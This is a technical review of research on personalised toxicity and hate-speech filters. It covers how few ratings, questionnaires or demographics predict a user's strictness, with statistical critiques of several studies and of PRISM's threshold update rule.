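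Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, came closer to measuring such a correlation. This is the published version of the study in which 857 Americans labelled posts as hateful or not. There were 56 posts, seven about each of eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues fitted a separate Rasch model to each group's seven posts, so every participant received a strictness score for each group.

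The paper does not report how strongly a person's eight scores correlate, which is the figure a filter needs. The scores did vary with people's opinions of the groups. Participants had rated the competence of a typical member of each group from 1 to 8, and each extra point went with a strictness score 0.07 logits higher for posts about that group. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale is therefore modest, at about half a logit, and part of it may come from people who think well of every group and flag more posts about all of them.

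Even if the correlations were available, they would understate the true ones, because a score based on seven posts is imprecise. In the simple model, seven contested ratings have a reliability of about 64%, so any two scores would correlate at only about 0.64 even if each participant were equally strict about all eight groups. A raw correlation of 0.3 could therefore mean a true correlation of nearly 0.5.

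The Berkeley data have the same problem, but worse. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, estimated two scores for each of 4,276 raters, one from comments targeting Black people and one from comments targeting white people. They called the difference the rater's "lean". Leans varied widely, but most of the variation could be noise, because the data included only 7,333 ratings of comments targeting white people, fewer than two per rater. The variation is therefore not strong evidence that strictness depends on the target. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested each rater's departure from her overall strictness, most of the departures were not statistically significant.

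Averages over many raters are more trustworthy. Among equally hateful comments, the median Black rater had 1.42 times the odds of giving a more hateful answer when the target was Black people rather than white people. For the median white rater, the figure was 0.97. The target's effect on ratings also differed by raters' political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) covers many more combinations of rater and target, and most show only small differences in labelling. So the target affects how strictly people rate, but knowing a user's group reveals little about her own pattern.

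The nearest thing to a within-person correlation comes from research on ideas of harm. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) gave 350 Americans short stories about borderline cases and asked how far they agreed that each was an example of bullying, prejudice, trauma or mental disorder. In one story, a woman unknowingly clutches her purse as two Black men walk towards her. People who applied one concept broadly tended to apply the others broadly, but the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.47. McGrath and Haslam attribute these correlations to a general tendency that affects all four concepts to different degrees. After allowing for measurement error, their model implies correlations from 0.34, between mental disorder and trauma, to 0.55, between bullying and prejudice.

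Judging that a story is an example of prejudice is not the same as being offended by a post, but these results still make both extremes unlikely. People seem to have a general readiness to see harm, but their judgments can still differ considerably between topics.

### Carrying strictness from one topic to another

The correlation between topics determines how much a rating on one topic should change predictions on another. Suppose a user has rated four posts about religion, and the system estimates her strictness at 0.5, as it did for the user who flagged three contested posts out of four. The next post is full of profanity. If strictness about religion and about profanity both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across users, and their correlation is *r*, the best estimate for profanity is

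0.5 × *r*

With a correlation of 0.3, the estimate is 0.15. A one-number model would carry over the full 0.5, which is right only if the correlation is 1.

| Correlation between topics | Estimated strictness about profanity | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of flagging a contested profane post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 57% |
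| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 62% |

The third column matters most for a new user. At a correlation of 0.3, the four ratings about religion reduce the standard deviation for profanity only from 1 to 0.98, while a single rating of a contested profane post would reduce it to 0.90. No number of ratings about religion could match that, because even perfect knowledge of her strictness about religion would reduce it only to 0.95. At a correlation of 0.6, four ratings about religion reduce it about as much as one rating about profanity.

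Some systems let one flag raise the estimate on every topic, which implies that users' sensitivities to different topics are highly correlated, whether or not the designers intended it. It is safer to estimate the correlations from many users' ratings and then apply them to each new user. This requires many ratings from each of many people, but the new user doesn't have to supply that many.

Scale habits also distort the correlations between topics. Suppose the true correlation between people's sensitivity to two topics is 0.3, and every score also includes a habit of agreeing that has half the variance of the sensitivity. Because the habit is the same for both topics, it raises the observed correlation to 0.53. Random error with the same variance would lower it to 0.20. Scale habits therefore make offence look more like a single trait than it is, while the random error in short tests has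 the opposite effect. The figures from McGrath and Haslam may be too high because people answered every story on the same agreement scale.

Errors in severity estimates can also look like a user's own sensitivities. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their language models rated comments targeting Muslims as more hateful than the models' general strictness would predict, and that the models generally did the opposite for comments targeting gay people. If a filter took its severity estimates from such a model, it would record a user as unusually lenient about comments targeting Muslims even if she judged them exactly as most people do.

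More detailed profiles also fit existing ratings better almost automatically. A model with eight topic scores per person can always fit them at least as well as a model with one score, because setting all eight to the same value gives the same result. Mostafazadeh Davani et al. and Sachdeva et al. used their topic scores to describe ratings they already had, not to predict judgments that raters had yet to make, so their results don't show whether eight rough scores would serve a user better than one steadier score.

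A model could predict a user's further ratings well and still mislead about what offends her. A user who tends to say yes when asked whether a post is offensive will probably keep saying yes, so a model that learns this habit will predict her next rating better than one that removes it. But the habit reflects how she uses the rating scale, and a filter that relied on it would hide posts she does not mind seeing.

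## Held-out tests: predicting a user's other ratings from a few

Researchers build a profile from *k* of a person's ratings and use it to predict that person's other, held-out ratings. They compare the score of these predictions with that of a model that makes the same predictions for everyone. The difference measures how much the *k* ratings improved the predictions.

Most profiles predict better than a model that ignores the person, because knowing how strict someone is already helps. A strictness-only baseline, which uses the text and one number for the person's strictness, is a harder test. If a detailed profile of the user who flagged the church joke and the sexual remark predicts her other ratings no better than this baseline does, the profile contains nothing useful about her reactions to religion or sex. Few studies report this comparison, although their published details sometimes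 show how it would turn out.

It also matters what the model has already seen. If researchers split the ratings at random, other people's labels for a test comment can end up in the training data, and the model may partly remember the comment instead of judging it. Splitting by text prevents this, but every test user then appears in training too, often with hundreds of ratings, so the test no longer resembles a cold start. The strictest design holds back both people and texts, and gives the model only *k* ratings from each new person. (Even then, the profile and the test ratings usually date from about the same time.)

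### One threshold per person

Kumar and colleagues tested the simplest kind of personal filter, a threshold on the score that Perspective gave each comment. For each participant, they looked for the threshold that best separated the comments she wanted to see from those she didn't. This is a strictness-only model, in which the Perspective score is the item's severity and the threshold is the person's strictness. The best single threshold for everyone was right 37% of the time. Personal thresholds were right 68% of the time on average, and 71.5% of participants got better results with their own threshold than with the shared one.

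Kumar and colleagues describe no held-out ratings, so they apparently chose each threshold and scored it on the same twenty or so answers. A threshold chosen that way reflects both the person's standards and chance variation in those answers. Participants who hid nothing received the maximum threshold of 1.0 and automatically a perfect score, even if they would have hidden the next comment. For 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0, which hides everything, though it is hard to believe that a fifth of people want that from a real feed.

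The shared threshold was also a weak baseline. Only 35% of the comments it hid were unwanted, and its accuracy was barely higher than 35%, which suggests that it hid nearly everything. If so, participants wanted to hide roughly 35% of what they read, and a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. This happened because Kumar and colleagues chose the thresholds by F1, which can be high for a filter that catches unwanted comments even if it also hides many harmless ones.

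A personal threshold may still be a sound idea, but the 31-point gain doesn't measure how well such a threshold would predict a person's next rating.

### Four contested comments

Kanclerz and colleagues ran a much better test on the Wikipedia aggression ratings, in which both the raters and the comments were new to the classifier. They divided the comments into three sets and the 2,450 raters into ten equal groups. They trained the classifier on nine groups' ratings of the first set and tested it on the tenth group's ratings of the third set. They used the second set only to build profiles. They did this ten times, so every rater served once as a new user.

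They expected the most contested comments to reveal the most about a person, so they ranked comments by a measure of controversy,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of raters who called the comment aggressive. It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.72 when a fifth of raters disagree with the rest, and 1 when they split evenly. One comment that scored 1 asked whether administrator rights now came in cornflake packets. Five raters found it aggressive and five did not.

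Kanclerz and colleagues tried three kinds of profile. The smallest held six conformity numbers, which measure how often a person agrees with the other raters about aggressive comments, harmless ones and overall. The class-based profile held two embeddings (lists of 300 numbers that represent what a text is about), one for the comments the person had called aggressive and one for those they had not. The annotation-based profile stored each rated comment separately, as an embedding plus four numbers, including the person's label and whether the majority agreed with it.

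With four contested comments per person, the conformity profile raised F1 on the aggressive class by 5.7 points and macro F1 by 3.2 points. The class-based profile raised them by 7.3 and 3.9 points. The best model used an annotation-based profile of 18 comments and gained over 10 points on the aggressive class.

The gains were largest on the comments people disagreed about most. On the most contested tenth of the test comments, the non-personalised model scored 21.3% and the best personalised model scored 44.0%.

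This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the impersonal model's F1 of 44% is low for comments that many raters find aggressive. If raters called 40% of these comments aggressive, a filter that flagged every comment would score 57%, and one that flagged half of them at random would score 44%. The impersonal model scored so low because it missed most of the aggression in this group. Personal information clearly helped, but the F1 scores alone don't show that the personalised model was good at telling which contested comments a given person would object to.

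Kanclerz and colleagues also left out raters who called nothing aggressive in the set used for profiles, so the result doesn't cover them. After four ratings with no flags, a platform can't tell whether a user is lenient or hasn't yet seen anything that offends her. Leaving such people out could bias the scores in either direction, since people who never flag anything are easy to predict once a system has recognised them, but four ratings aren't enough to do that.

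### Most of the gain could be strictness

The six conformity numbers came within 2.7 points of the best model, which had 5,772 inputs. Conformity is nearly the same as strictness, because a strict person agrees with the majority about aggressive comments and often disagrees about harmless ones, while a lenient person does the reverse. The narrow gap suggests that much of what the larger profiles captured was strictness.

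The design of the classifier points to a stronger conclusion. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

log odds of "aggressive" = (sum for the new comment) + (sum for the person's profile)

The second sum is the same for every comment she reads, so this is the simple model again, with the comment's sum as *b* and the profile's sum as *s*. Of the 5,772 inputs, 300 described the new comment and 304 described each of the 18 rated ones, so none combined the two. However much the profile contained about religious jokes, it could only make the filter stricter or more lenient about all comments.

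All the gains in this study therefore come from one number per person. Bigger profiles presumably did better because they gave a better estimate of that number. Kanclerz and colleagues showed, on new people and new texts, that a handful of ratings can measure strictness well enough to be useful. They also concluded that a few documents can capture a user's individual beliefs, but their models had no way to use beliefs about particular kinds of comment.

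### What strictness leaves unexplained

A later study by an overlapping team, *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?* (Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to measuring how much more there is to learn. To prevent data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during training, the team split the same Wikipedia comments so that none appeared in both training and testing. The raters did appear in both, so the test covers users who had already contributed many ratings to the training data.

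They compared four models:

| What the model knows about the rater | F1, aggressive class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7% | 72.6% |
| Strictness | 60.5% | 76.8% |
| A learned list of 50 numbers | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| An identifying token, with the language model retrained | 70.0% | 81.9% |

The strictness model uses a score for how far a rater's labels differ from the average labels for the same texts. A single linear layer adds this score to the evidence from the comment, so the model is nearly a strictness-only baseline. The model with 50 numbers per rater instead multiplies those numbers by the features of the comment, so it can learn that a particular person reacts more strongly than others to some kinds of text.

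Strictness accounts for 7.8 of the 12.7 points (about 61%) that the 50-number model gained over the one that ignored the rater. Individual tastes probably explain some of the other 4.9 points, although the model's extra layers may also contribute. The model had hundreds of ratings from which to learn those tastes, so its results give no reason to think that four ratings would be enough.

The model in the last row of the table is the only one whose underlying language model was retrained for the task (a step called fine-tuning). The study has no fine-tuned model that ignores the rater, so the effect of fine-tuning cannot be separated from the effect of using information about the rater. The same four models were also tested on a third dataset, of comments on newspaper opinion articles. For spotting antagonistic comments, the three models without fine-tuning had macro F1 scores between 46%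 and 50%, while the fine-tuned one reached 74%. Information about the rater is unlikely to explain most of that gap, because the other two personalised models hardly improved on the text-only one.

In *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography*, Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz made a fairer comparison by also fine-tuning the text-only model. They used the Berkeley data, kept raters with at least 20 ratings and trained on about 13 ratings from each. The best personalised model raised macro F1 from 52.9% to 59.9% for hate speech, from 42.6% to 46.9% for insults and from 41.6% to 51.1% for violence. These gains of roughly 4 to 10 points are a reasonable guide to what about a dozen ratings can add to a competent text model. They may be slightly off because each rater's ratings were split between training and test, so the training data could include other people's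 labels for a test comment. The researchers didn't test a model that used only a strictness score for each rater, so we can't tell how much of the gain that score alone would have captured.

### Profiles written in words

Language models can take a person's ratings as text, which gives them a way to connect her earlier answers with the new post. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model received the person's past ratings directly. In the other, a second model turned those ratings into a short description of her values, and the predicting model received only the description.

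The design was sound. Sorensen and colleagues trained on half the raters and tested on the other half. For each new rater, they used some ratings to build the profile and kept at least two for the test. They also trained a comparison model with no information about the rater. They compared the models by the probability each gave to the answer the person actually chose, which is a more sensitive measure than counting right and wrong predictions.

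A person's own ratings improved predictions significantly on all four of the large datasets, including a sample of the survey by Kumar and colleagues. The descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, kept more than 70% of that improvement, and a user can read and correct them. But several descriptions can fit the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may then pick one arbitrarily. If a user flagged a church joke and a sexual remark, the model could write that she dislikes mockery of religion, that she dislikes sexual content, or that she has traditional values, and each description would lead to different predictions.

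They also sorted raters into a few groups and gave everyone in a group the same description, which indirectly tests whether people differ in more than strictness. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, two groups kept 60% of the improvement, and their descriptions amounted to "tolerant" and "sensitive". Eight groups did about as well as a separate description for each person.

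That is roughly what strictness alone would produce. If people differed only in a normally distributed strictness, dividing them at the average would keep 2/π, or 64%, of the variation between them. (Sorensen and colleagues measured information, not variation, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.)

In the survey data, grouping kept a much smaller part of the improvement, though still at least 20%, and the descriptions mentioned specifics such as tolerance of profanity and discomfort with stereotyping. This fits the idea that people have separate sensitivities to separate topics. It could also mean that the method failed to find the best groups, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge.

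Each profile held a random number of the person's ratings, from two up to all but two. Raters in the survey sample had given about 43 ratings each, so a typical profile there held around 20. Profiles for DICES held far more. So a language model can probably learn something beyond strictness from 20 ratings, but it is still unclear whether it can from four.

### How many ratings, and which ones

A learning curve shows how the score changes as *k* grows. Kanclerz and colleagues plotted theirs for every *k* from 1 to 20 and found that even a single rated comment improved the score significantly. The conformity numbers did best with one to three comments. The class-based profile peaked at four comments, and the annotation-based profile peaked at 18. The conformity model gained very little after 15.

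They recommend having the user rate four or five contested comments, as a compromise between accuracy and annoyance. That seems sensible for estimating how strict a user is, since most of the benefit comes from the first few ratings, as we would expect from the theory of contested items. The curve can't show how many ratings it takes to learn about topics, because the models behind it couldn't use topics.

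The choice of comments mattered almost as much as the number. Kanclerz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them: the most contested comments, the most contested comments balanced between those the person labelled aggressive and those they labelled harmless, the comments that most raters found aggressive, and a random selection. The most contested comments worked best for 14 of the 20 values of *k* with class-based profiles and for 17 of the 20 with annotation-based ones. Random selection was almost always worse than a deliberate choice.

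Choosing the right texts for a user to rate can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. In *PALS*, Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues (2023) added one rating per person at a time and compared several rules for picking the next text. Picking by controversy cut the data needed to between 25% and 40% of the original amount. Controversy ranks the texts in the same order for every user, so this saving doesn't require tailoring the choice of texts to each person. Some of their other rules do tailor it, including one that picks texts flagged more often than those the user has already rated and another that picks texts rated by people with whom the user has not yet been compared.

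The model in these experiments was again simple, with a single learned bias for each rater. The results are therefore good evidence that contested texts measure *strictness* efficiently, but such texts may not be the best way to find out what in particular a person minds. If the four most contested comments are all about politics, a person's ratings of them will help little in predicting their reaction to profanity. A system meant to learn what a person minds would need to spread its questions across topics.

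### Personalising from one example

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) sounds much more optimistic. It reports that a language model can adapt to a user's preferences from as little as one example. The method changes only the prompt, which contains some general examples of harmful and harmless text, then one or more examples from the user, and then the new text to classify.

The test behind that claim used computer-altered variants of 100 harmful texts from each of three datasets. It measured whether the model, after seeing one variant of a text, would block the others. Without any help from the user, the model already blocked 93% to 97% of the toxic variants, depending on how heavily the text had been altered. After seeing one variant, it blocked more than 99%.

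So the example helped, but there was little room for improvement, and recognising an altered copy of a text is much easier than predicting what else the person would find offensive. A user who flags one joke about a church has not said whether she minds jokes about mosques, or sermons, or all jokes. The test had no real users whose later judgments could show which she minds.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated users who wanted to block or allow a whole category. With enough general examples, the model blocked over 98% of toxic texts even when none of the examples was toxic, because it already treated toxic text as harmful. Getting it to allow toxic text was harder. One or two toxic examples marked "benign" worked when the prompt held few other examples, but they became less effective as general examples were added, and reliable results required four or more examples marked "benign." Stating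 in a written definition that toxic text was acceptable also helped.

This difference matters for lenient users. The general examples pull the prediction back towards the usual view, rather like the prior in the simple model. When that view is "block", a user who wants less filtering has to supply more evidence than one who wants more. Real users would probably find this even harder, because most people object to something in a category.

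### PRISM and its headline score

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system called PRISM. For each user, it keeps a threshold on each of the ten Berkeley scales, such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. Several copies of the language model GPT-4.1-mini examine each post in different roles, including sociologist, linguist and psychologist. Another copy can play the user, and a final one combines their opinions into a decision.

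The researchers chose 100 raters from the Berkeley data who had each given 10 to 25 ratings. PRISM scored a macro F1 of 81.5%, compared with 61.8% for a universal rule. A single copy of the language model with the same personal profile scored 74.5%, so on these figures most of the gain came from the profile and the language model's reading of the post, and the division into roles added the other 7 points.

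The universal rule is too weak to show what personalisation added, because it flagged any comment above a fixed cut-off and wasn't trained to predict the labels. For comparison, Gajewska and colleagues cite a score of 80.5% for BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets that uses no information about individual users. The one-point difference doesn't show that PRISM is better or that personalisation is useless, because BERTweet's score comes from a 2023 study by Antypas and Camacho-Collados with a different test set-up, and predicting one person's label is a different task from predicting a group's.

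A strictness-only baseline would have been more informative. It would also have been easy to build, because Gajewska and colleagues had already estimated every rater's strictness. They used those estimates to pick about 20 people from each of five bands, from very strict to very lenient, which probably gave extreme raters more weight than a random sample would have. One shared rule works worst for extreme raters, and a single strictness number would help most in predicting their ratings.

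It is also unclear whether the 81.5% comes from held-out ratings. The test covered 1,702 ratings from 100 raters, an average of 17 each, which is about what we would expect if it used every rating from people who gave 10 to 25. The paper describes holding ratings back only for its learning curve. The headline test therefore seems to include ratings that were also used to build the profiles.

PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that the raters considered hateful, but it also classed 311 of the 950 neutral ones as hateful, so a user would lose about a third of the acceptable posts in a test set like this one. Gajewska and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that seeing unwanted harmful content is usually worse for a user than losing some borderline posts. That is surely right for some users, but a lenient user wants a personal filter mainly to see more, and almost all of this filter's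 errors hide acceptable posts.

For the learning curve, Gajewska and colleagues did use held-out ratings. They built each profile from a person's first *k* ratings, for *k* from 2 to 22, and predicted the rest. PRISM beat the universal rule starting at *k* = 2, and they take this as a sign that new users benefit immediately.

The system can't have learned much about anyone from two ratings, though. At that stage the profile is still close to the default that every new user receives, so most of the early advantage must come from the default settings and the language model. The paper notes that the default profile with a little feedback did much better than the average of the raters' profiles. The right comparison would be between *k* = 2 and *k* = 0, with everything else the same. Later in the curve, a change in the score may reflect a change in the people, because each step includes only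 those with at least *k* + 3 ratings. By *k* = 22, only those who gave 25 remain.

### How PRISM updates a profile

PRISM's update rule is published in full, and working through it shows how a reasonable-looking profile can learn the wrong thing. After each rating, the system calculates a step size from the number of ratings so far, *n*:

step = 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − *n*/100)

It then moves some of the thresholds towards the scores of the post:

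new threshold = (1 − step) × old threshold + step × score

If the user flagged the post, the system does this for every scale on which the post scored *below* her threshold. If she did not flag it, the system does this for every scale on which the post scored more than 0.1 *above* her threshold.

Suppose a new user starts with all her thresholds at 0.5, and the first post she flags is a violent threat that scores 0.9 for violence and 0.1 for insult. The step is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.298. The violence score is above her threshold, so the violence threshold stays at 0.5. The insult score is below it, so the insult threshold becomes

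0.702 × 0.5 + 0.298 × 0.1 = 0.38

She objected to violence, and the system has concluded that she is more sensitive to insults. If she goes on to flag three more posts with the same scores, it becomes more convinced each time:

| Violent posts flagged | Violence threshold | Insult threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

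PRISM translates thresholds into words for the language model. The paper's sample instruction describes a user with a threshold of 0.2 for identity attacks as "highly sensitive". By the fourth flag, the system could be giving its experts a similar description of this user's sensitivity to insults, although she has never rated an insulting post.

The system errs by treating a flag as a complaint about every scale. If a person flags a post when *at least one* score exceeds her limit, then leaving a post alone means every score was acceptable, and the system is right to raise any threshold the post exceeded. But a flag means only that at least one score was too high. Here the violence score completely explains the flag, so the low insult score is no evidence about her limit for insults.

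A better rule would change nothing when some score already exceeds its threshold. When none does, it could lower the threshold the post came closest to exceeding, since that is the most likely reason for the flag. The system would still have to guess, but it would no longer lower the thresholds for content the post didn't contain.

PRISM's weights for the ten scales have a related flaw. They are supposed to show which scales matter to the user, but the formula uses only how widely the scores vary among the posts she has seen. So two users who saw the same posts and gave opposite answers would get identical weights.

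The update rule pushes the filter towards hiding too much, and nearly all of PRISM's errors are of that kind. The rule may not be the main cause, because language models can be stricter than most people to begin with. The nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol placed on the Berkeley scale were stricter than most people. In principle the thresholds can recover, since a user's insult threshold goes back up if she sees an insulting post and doesn't flag it. But the lower the threshold falls, the fewer such posts the filter will show her.

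## Questionnaires and demographics in place of ratings

The filter must decide which posts to show a new user before she has rated any. It could treat her as an average user until she rates something. It could ask for her age, religion or sexual orientation and start from the average for people like her. Or it could ask about her attitudes and habits online, such as whether she thinks toxic comments are a problem. Answering personal questions takes time and means giving up some privacy, so they are worth asking only if the answers predict her judgments better than the population average does.

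### How far groups differ

Kumar and colleagues asked participants about their backgrounds and estimated how each trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. An odds ratio of 1 means people with the trait had the same odds as the comparison group.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
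| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but the difference between men and women was not. Some attitudes mattered as much as any demographic trait. Participants who thought law enforcement was most responsible for dealing with toxic posts had about twice the odds of those who held the sender responsible.

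The figures for targets and witnesses of toxic content are less reliable, because participants answered those questions after rating the comments. Someone who has just called fifteen comments toxic may be more likely to describe an old argument as abuse. Rating the comments would then have partly influenced the answer, and the same question would predict less for a new user who hasn't rated any.

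Group differences also vary from study to study. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected judgments of AI harm, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, as did the targets of abuse in the older survey. But more educated people gave lower ratings, whereas Kumar's participants with advanced degrees were stricter. *Who and What?* found no rater characteristic that reliably predicted ratings on its own in the Berkeley data or in POPQUORN, a collection that includes offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments. Combinations of characteristics could still matter. Older conservatives gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, so a filter that adjusted for age alone would adjust in the wrong direction for one of these groups.

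### What an odds ratio says about one person

Suppose 30% of users who are not LGBTQ+ would call a certain comment toxic. Their odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. With an odds ratio of 1.6, the odds for an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ user are 0.69, and the probability is

0.69 / (1 + 0.69) = 41%

So 59 of every 100 such users would still not call the comment toxic. A filter that hides whatever its user will probably object to would show the comment to both groups. Knowing the user's sexual orientation would change the filter's decision only for comments that between about 38% and 50% of the comparison group call toxic.

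In the simple model of strictness, an odds ratio of 1.64 is a shift of about 0.5 logits. That is as large as the shift for the user who flagged three of four contested posts, but it leaves much more uncertainty about a person's strictness. About 16% of the participants were LGBTQ+. If strictness has a standard deviation of 1 across all users, a gap of 0.5 between LGBTQ+ users and everyone else accounts for 0.16 × 0.84 × 0.5², or 3.4%, of the variance. Knowing which group a person belongs to therefore reduces the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.98, whereas the four ratings reduced it to 0.72. If we picked one LGBTQ+ user and one other user at random, the other user would be stricter about 36% of the time.

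Kumar and colleagues also tried a separate filter threshold for each group. Separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ and other participants left accuracy at 37%, the same as with the shared threshold. Setting thresholds by age helped most, raising accuracy to 44%, but a filter that hid nothing would have scored roughly 65%.

### What survey answers add

A single trait is weak evidence of what a person finds offensive, but a model can combine many. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) gave the language model RoBERTa each comment with a few sentences about the person who rated it. Some sentences gave demographics, such as age, race and the importance of religion. Others gave survey answers about which kinds of site the person used, whether she had seen or been a target of toxic comments, and whether she thought such comments were a problem. The model predicted her rating of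 the comment on a scale from 0 to 4.

Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, compared three other methods on the same survey data:

- **In-context learning:** they put the information about the rater into a prompt and asked Mistral or GPT-3.5 for the rating, without training either model on the task.
- **Embeddings:** an OpenAI model turned the comment and the information about the rater into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to predict ratings from it.
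- **Collaborative filtering:** a network learned a list of numbers for each rater from that rater's past ratings, as a film recommendation system might.

The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. It omits collaborative filtering, which barely reduced the error. The error was about 0.80, compared with 0.81 for a RoBERTa model that had the same information but didn't use collaborative filtering. The method would also be a poor choice for a new user, whose list of numbers would start out random.

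| Information about the rater | Fleisig and colleagues, RoBERTa | Jaggi and colleagues, Mistral prompt | Jaggi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 prompt | Jaggi and colleagues, larger embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
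| Past ratings | not tested | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| All three | not tested | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The results from the prompted models best indicate how well predictions would work for a new user, because these models had not trained on other ratings by the same people. Survey answers cut these models' error by 0.05 or 0.06, while demographics cut it by only 0.02. Survey answers also did as well as past ratings, which is encouraging for anyone designing a sign-up form. But an improvement of 0.06 is small on a scale from 0 to 4, and the answers about being a target or a witness may reflect the ratings.

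Differences of a few hundredths may also be chance. Adding survey answers to past ratings raised the larger embedding model's error from 0.66 to 0.69. When Fleisig and colleagues tested one trait at a time, the model given the rater's LGBT status had an error of 1.0, compared with 0.88 for the model given no information about the rater. Even a useless trait shouldn't raise the error that much, so the training itself probably adds error about as large as some of the reported gains. I would not put much weight on their ranking of single traits, in which opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem (0.87) came just ahead of race (0.88).

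### Why guessed demographics did as well as true ones

Jaggi and colleagues also had a model predict each rater's demographics from her other answers, then used the predictions in place of the real demographics. When survey answers and past ratings were also included, the error rose only slightly for three models: from 0.69 to 0.70 for Mistral, from 0.72 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.66 to 0.67 for the smaller embedding model. It rose more for the larger embedding model, from 0.61 to 0.66.

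The guesses about LGBT status were right 38% of the time, while answering "no" for everyone would have been right 81% of the time. The guesses about race were right 47% of the time, though 71% of the survey's participants were White.

Inaccurate guesses about demographics could replace the true data because the true data barely improved the predictions. With no demographics at all, Mistral's error was 0.70, GPT-3.5's was 0.73 and the smaller embedding model's was 0.67. Each figure is within 0.01 of that model's error with true demographics and with guessed ones. The guesses also contained no new information, since the model had derived them from answers that the predictor already had. Jaggi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences may explain their ratings better than demographic trends do, and the results for these three models support that conclusion.

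### Learning the group or learning the person

The RoBERTa model gained much more from demographics than the prompted models did, possibly because it had learned to recognise individual raters. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so most of a test rater's twenty or so ratings were probably in the training data. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person. A description such as "a 55 - 64 year old white female" who is a parent and politically independent, with several survey answers attached, therefore usually identifies one rater. The model could learn to predict her ratings without learning anything about how women, parents or independents rate in general.

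Fleisig and colleagues tested explicit identifiers for annotators, which raised the error from 0.88 to 0.92. They suggest that a language model makes poor use of arbitrary labels. If so, the model might still recognize individual annotators from descriptions in words, which can be just as distinctive as identifiers and much easier for it to use.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help a model predict individual raters' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 2,614 raters in all, giving it the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number identifying the rater. When the test raters also appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions, but the identifying number improved them far more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For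 raters who were not in the training data, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

They then separated raters with a unique combination of traits from those with a common one. In the offensiveness data, for instance, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree. The gains from demographics were largest for the unique raters and inconsistent for the others, so the model had mostly used the traits to tell people apart.

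This is the strongest evidence against relying on demographics for a cold start, but it has limits. The model was trained on only 183 offensiveness raters, too few to learn a subtle pattern, and the four traits did not include religion, sexual orientation or attitudes. Sorensen and colleagues covered more traits, but on their sample of the Kumar survey, demographics improved predictions for new raters only by a small, statistically insignificant amount, unlike a person's own ratings.

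Once a model has someone's ratings, knowing her demographic group seems to add nothing. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) built a model with a separate component for each rater and a shared component for each demographic group. The model performed no better with the real groups than with randomly assigned ones. The researchers relate this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

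### Disagreement within a country

Nationality isn't always a good guide to what someone finds offensive, even though people in one country share laws, media and taboos. *Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) examined hate speech labels from 1,064 raters in Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two raters from Singapore agreed with each other less often than a Singaporean agreed with an American.

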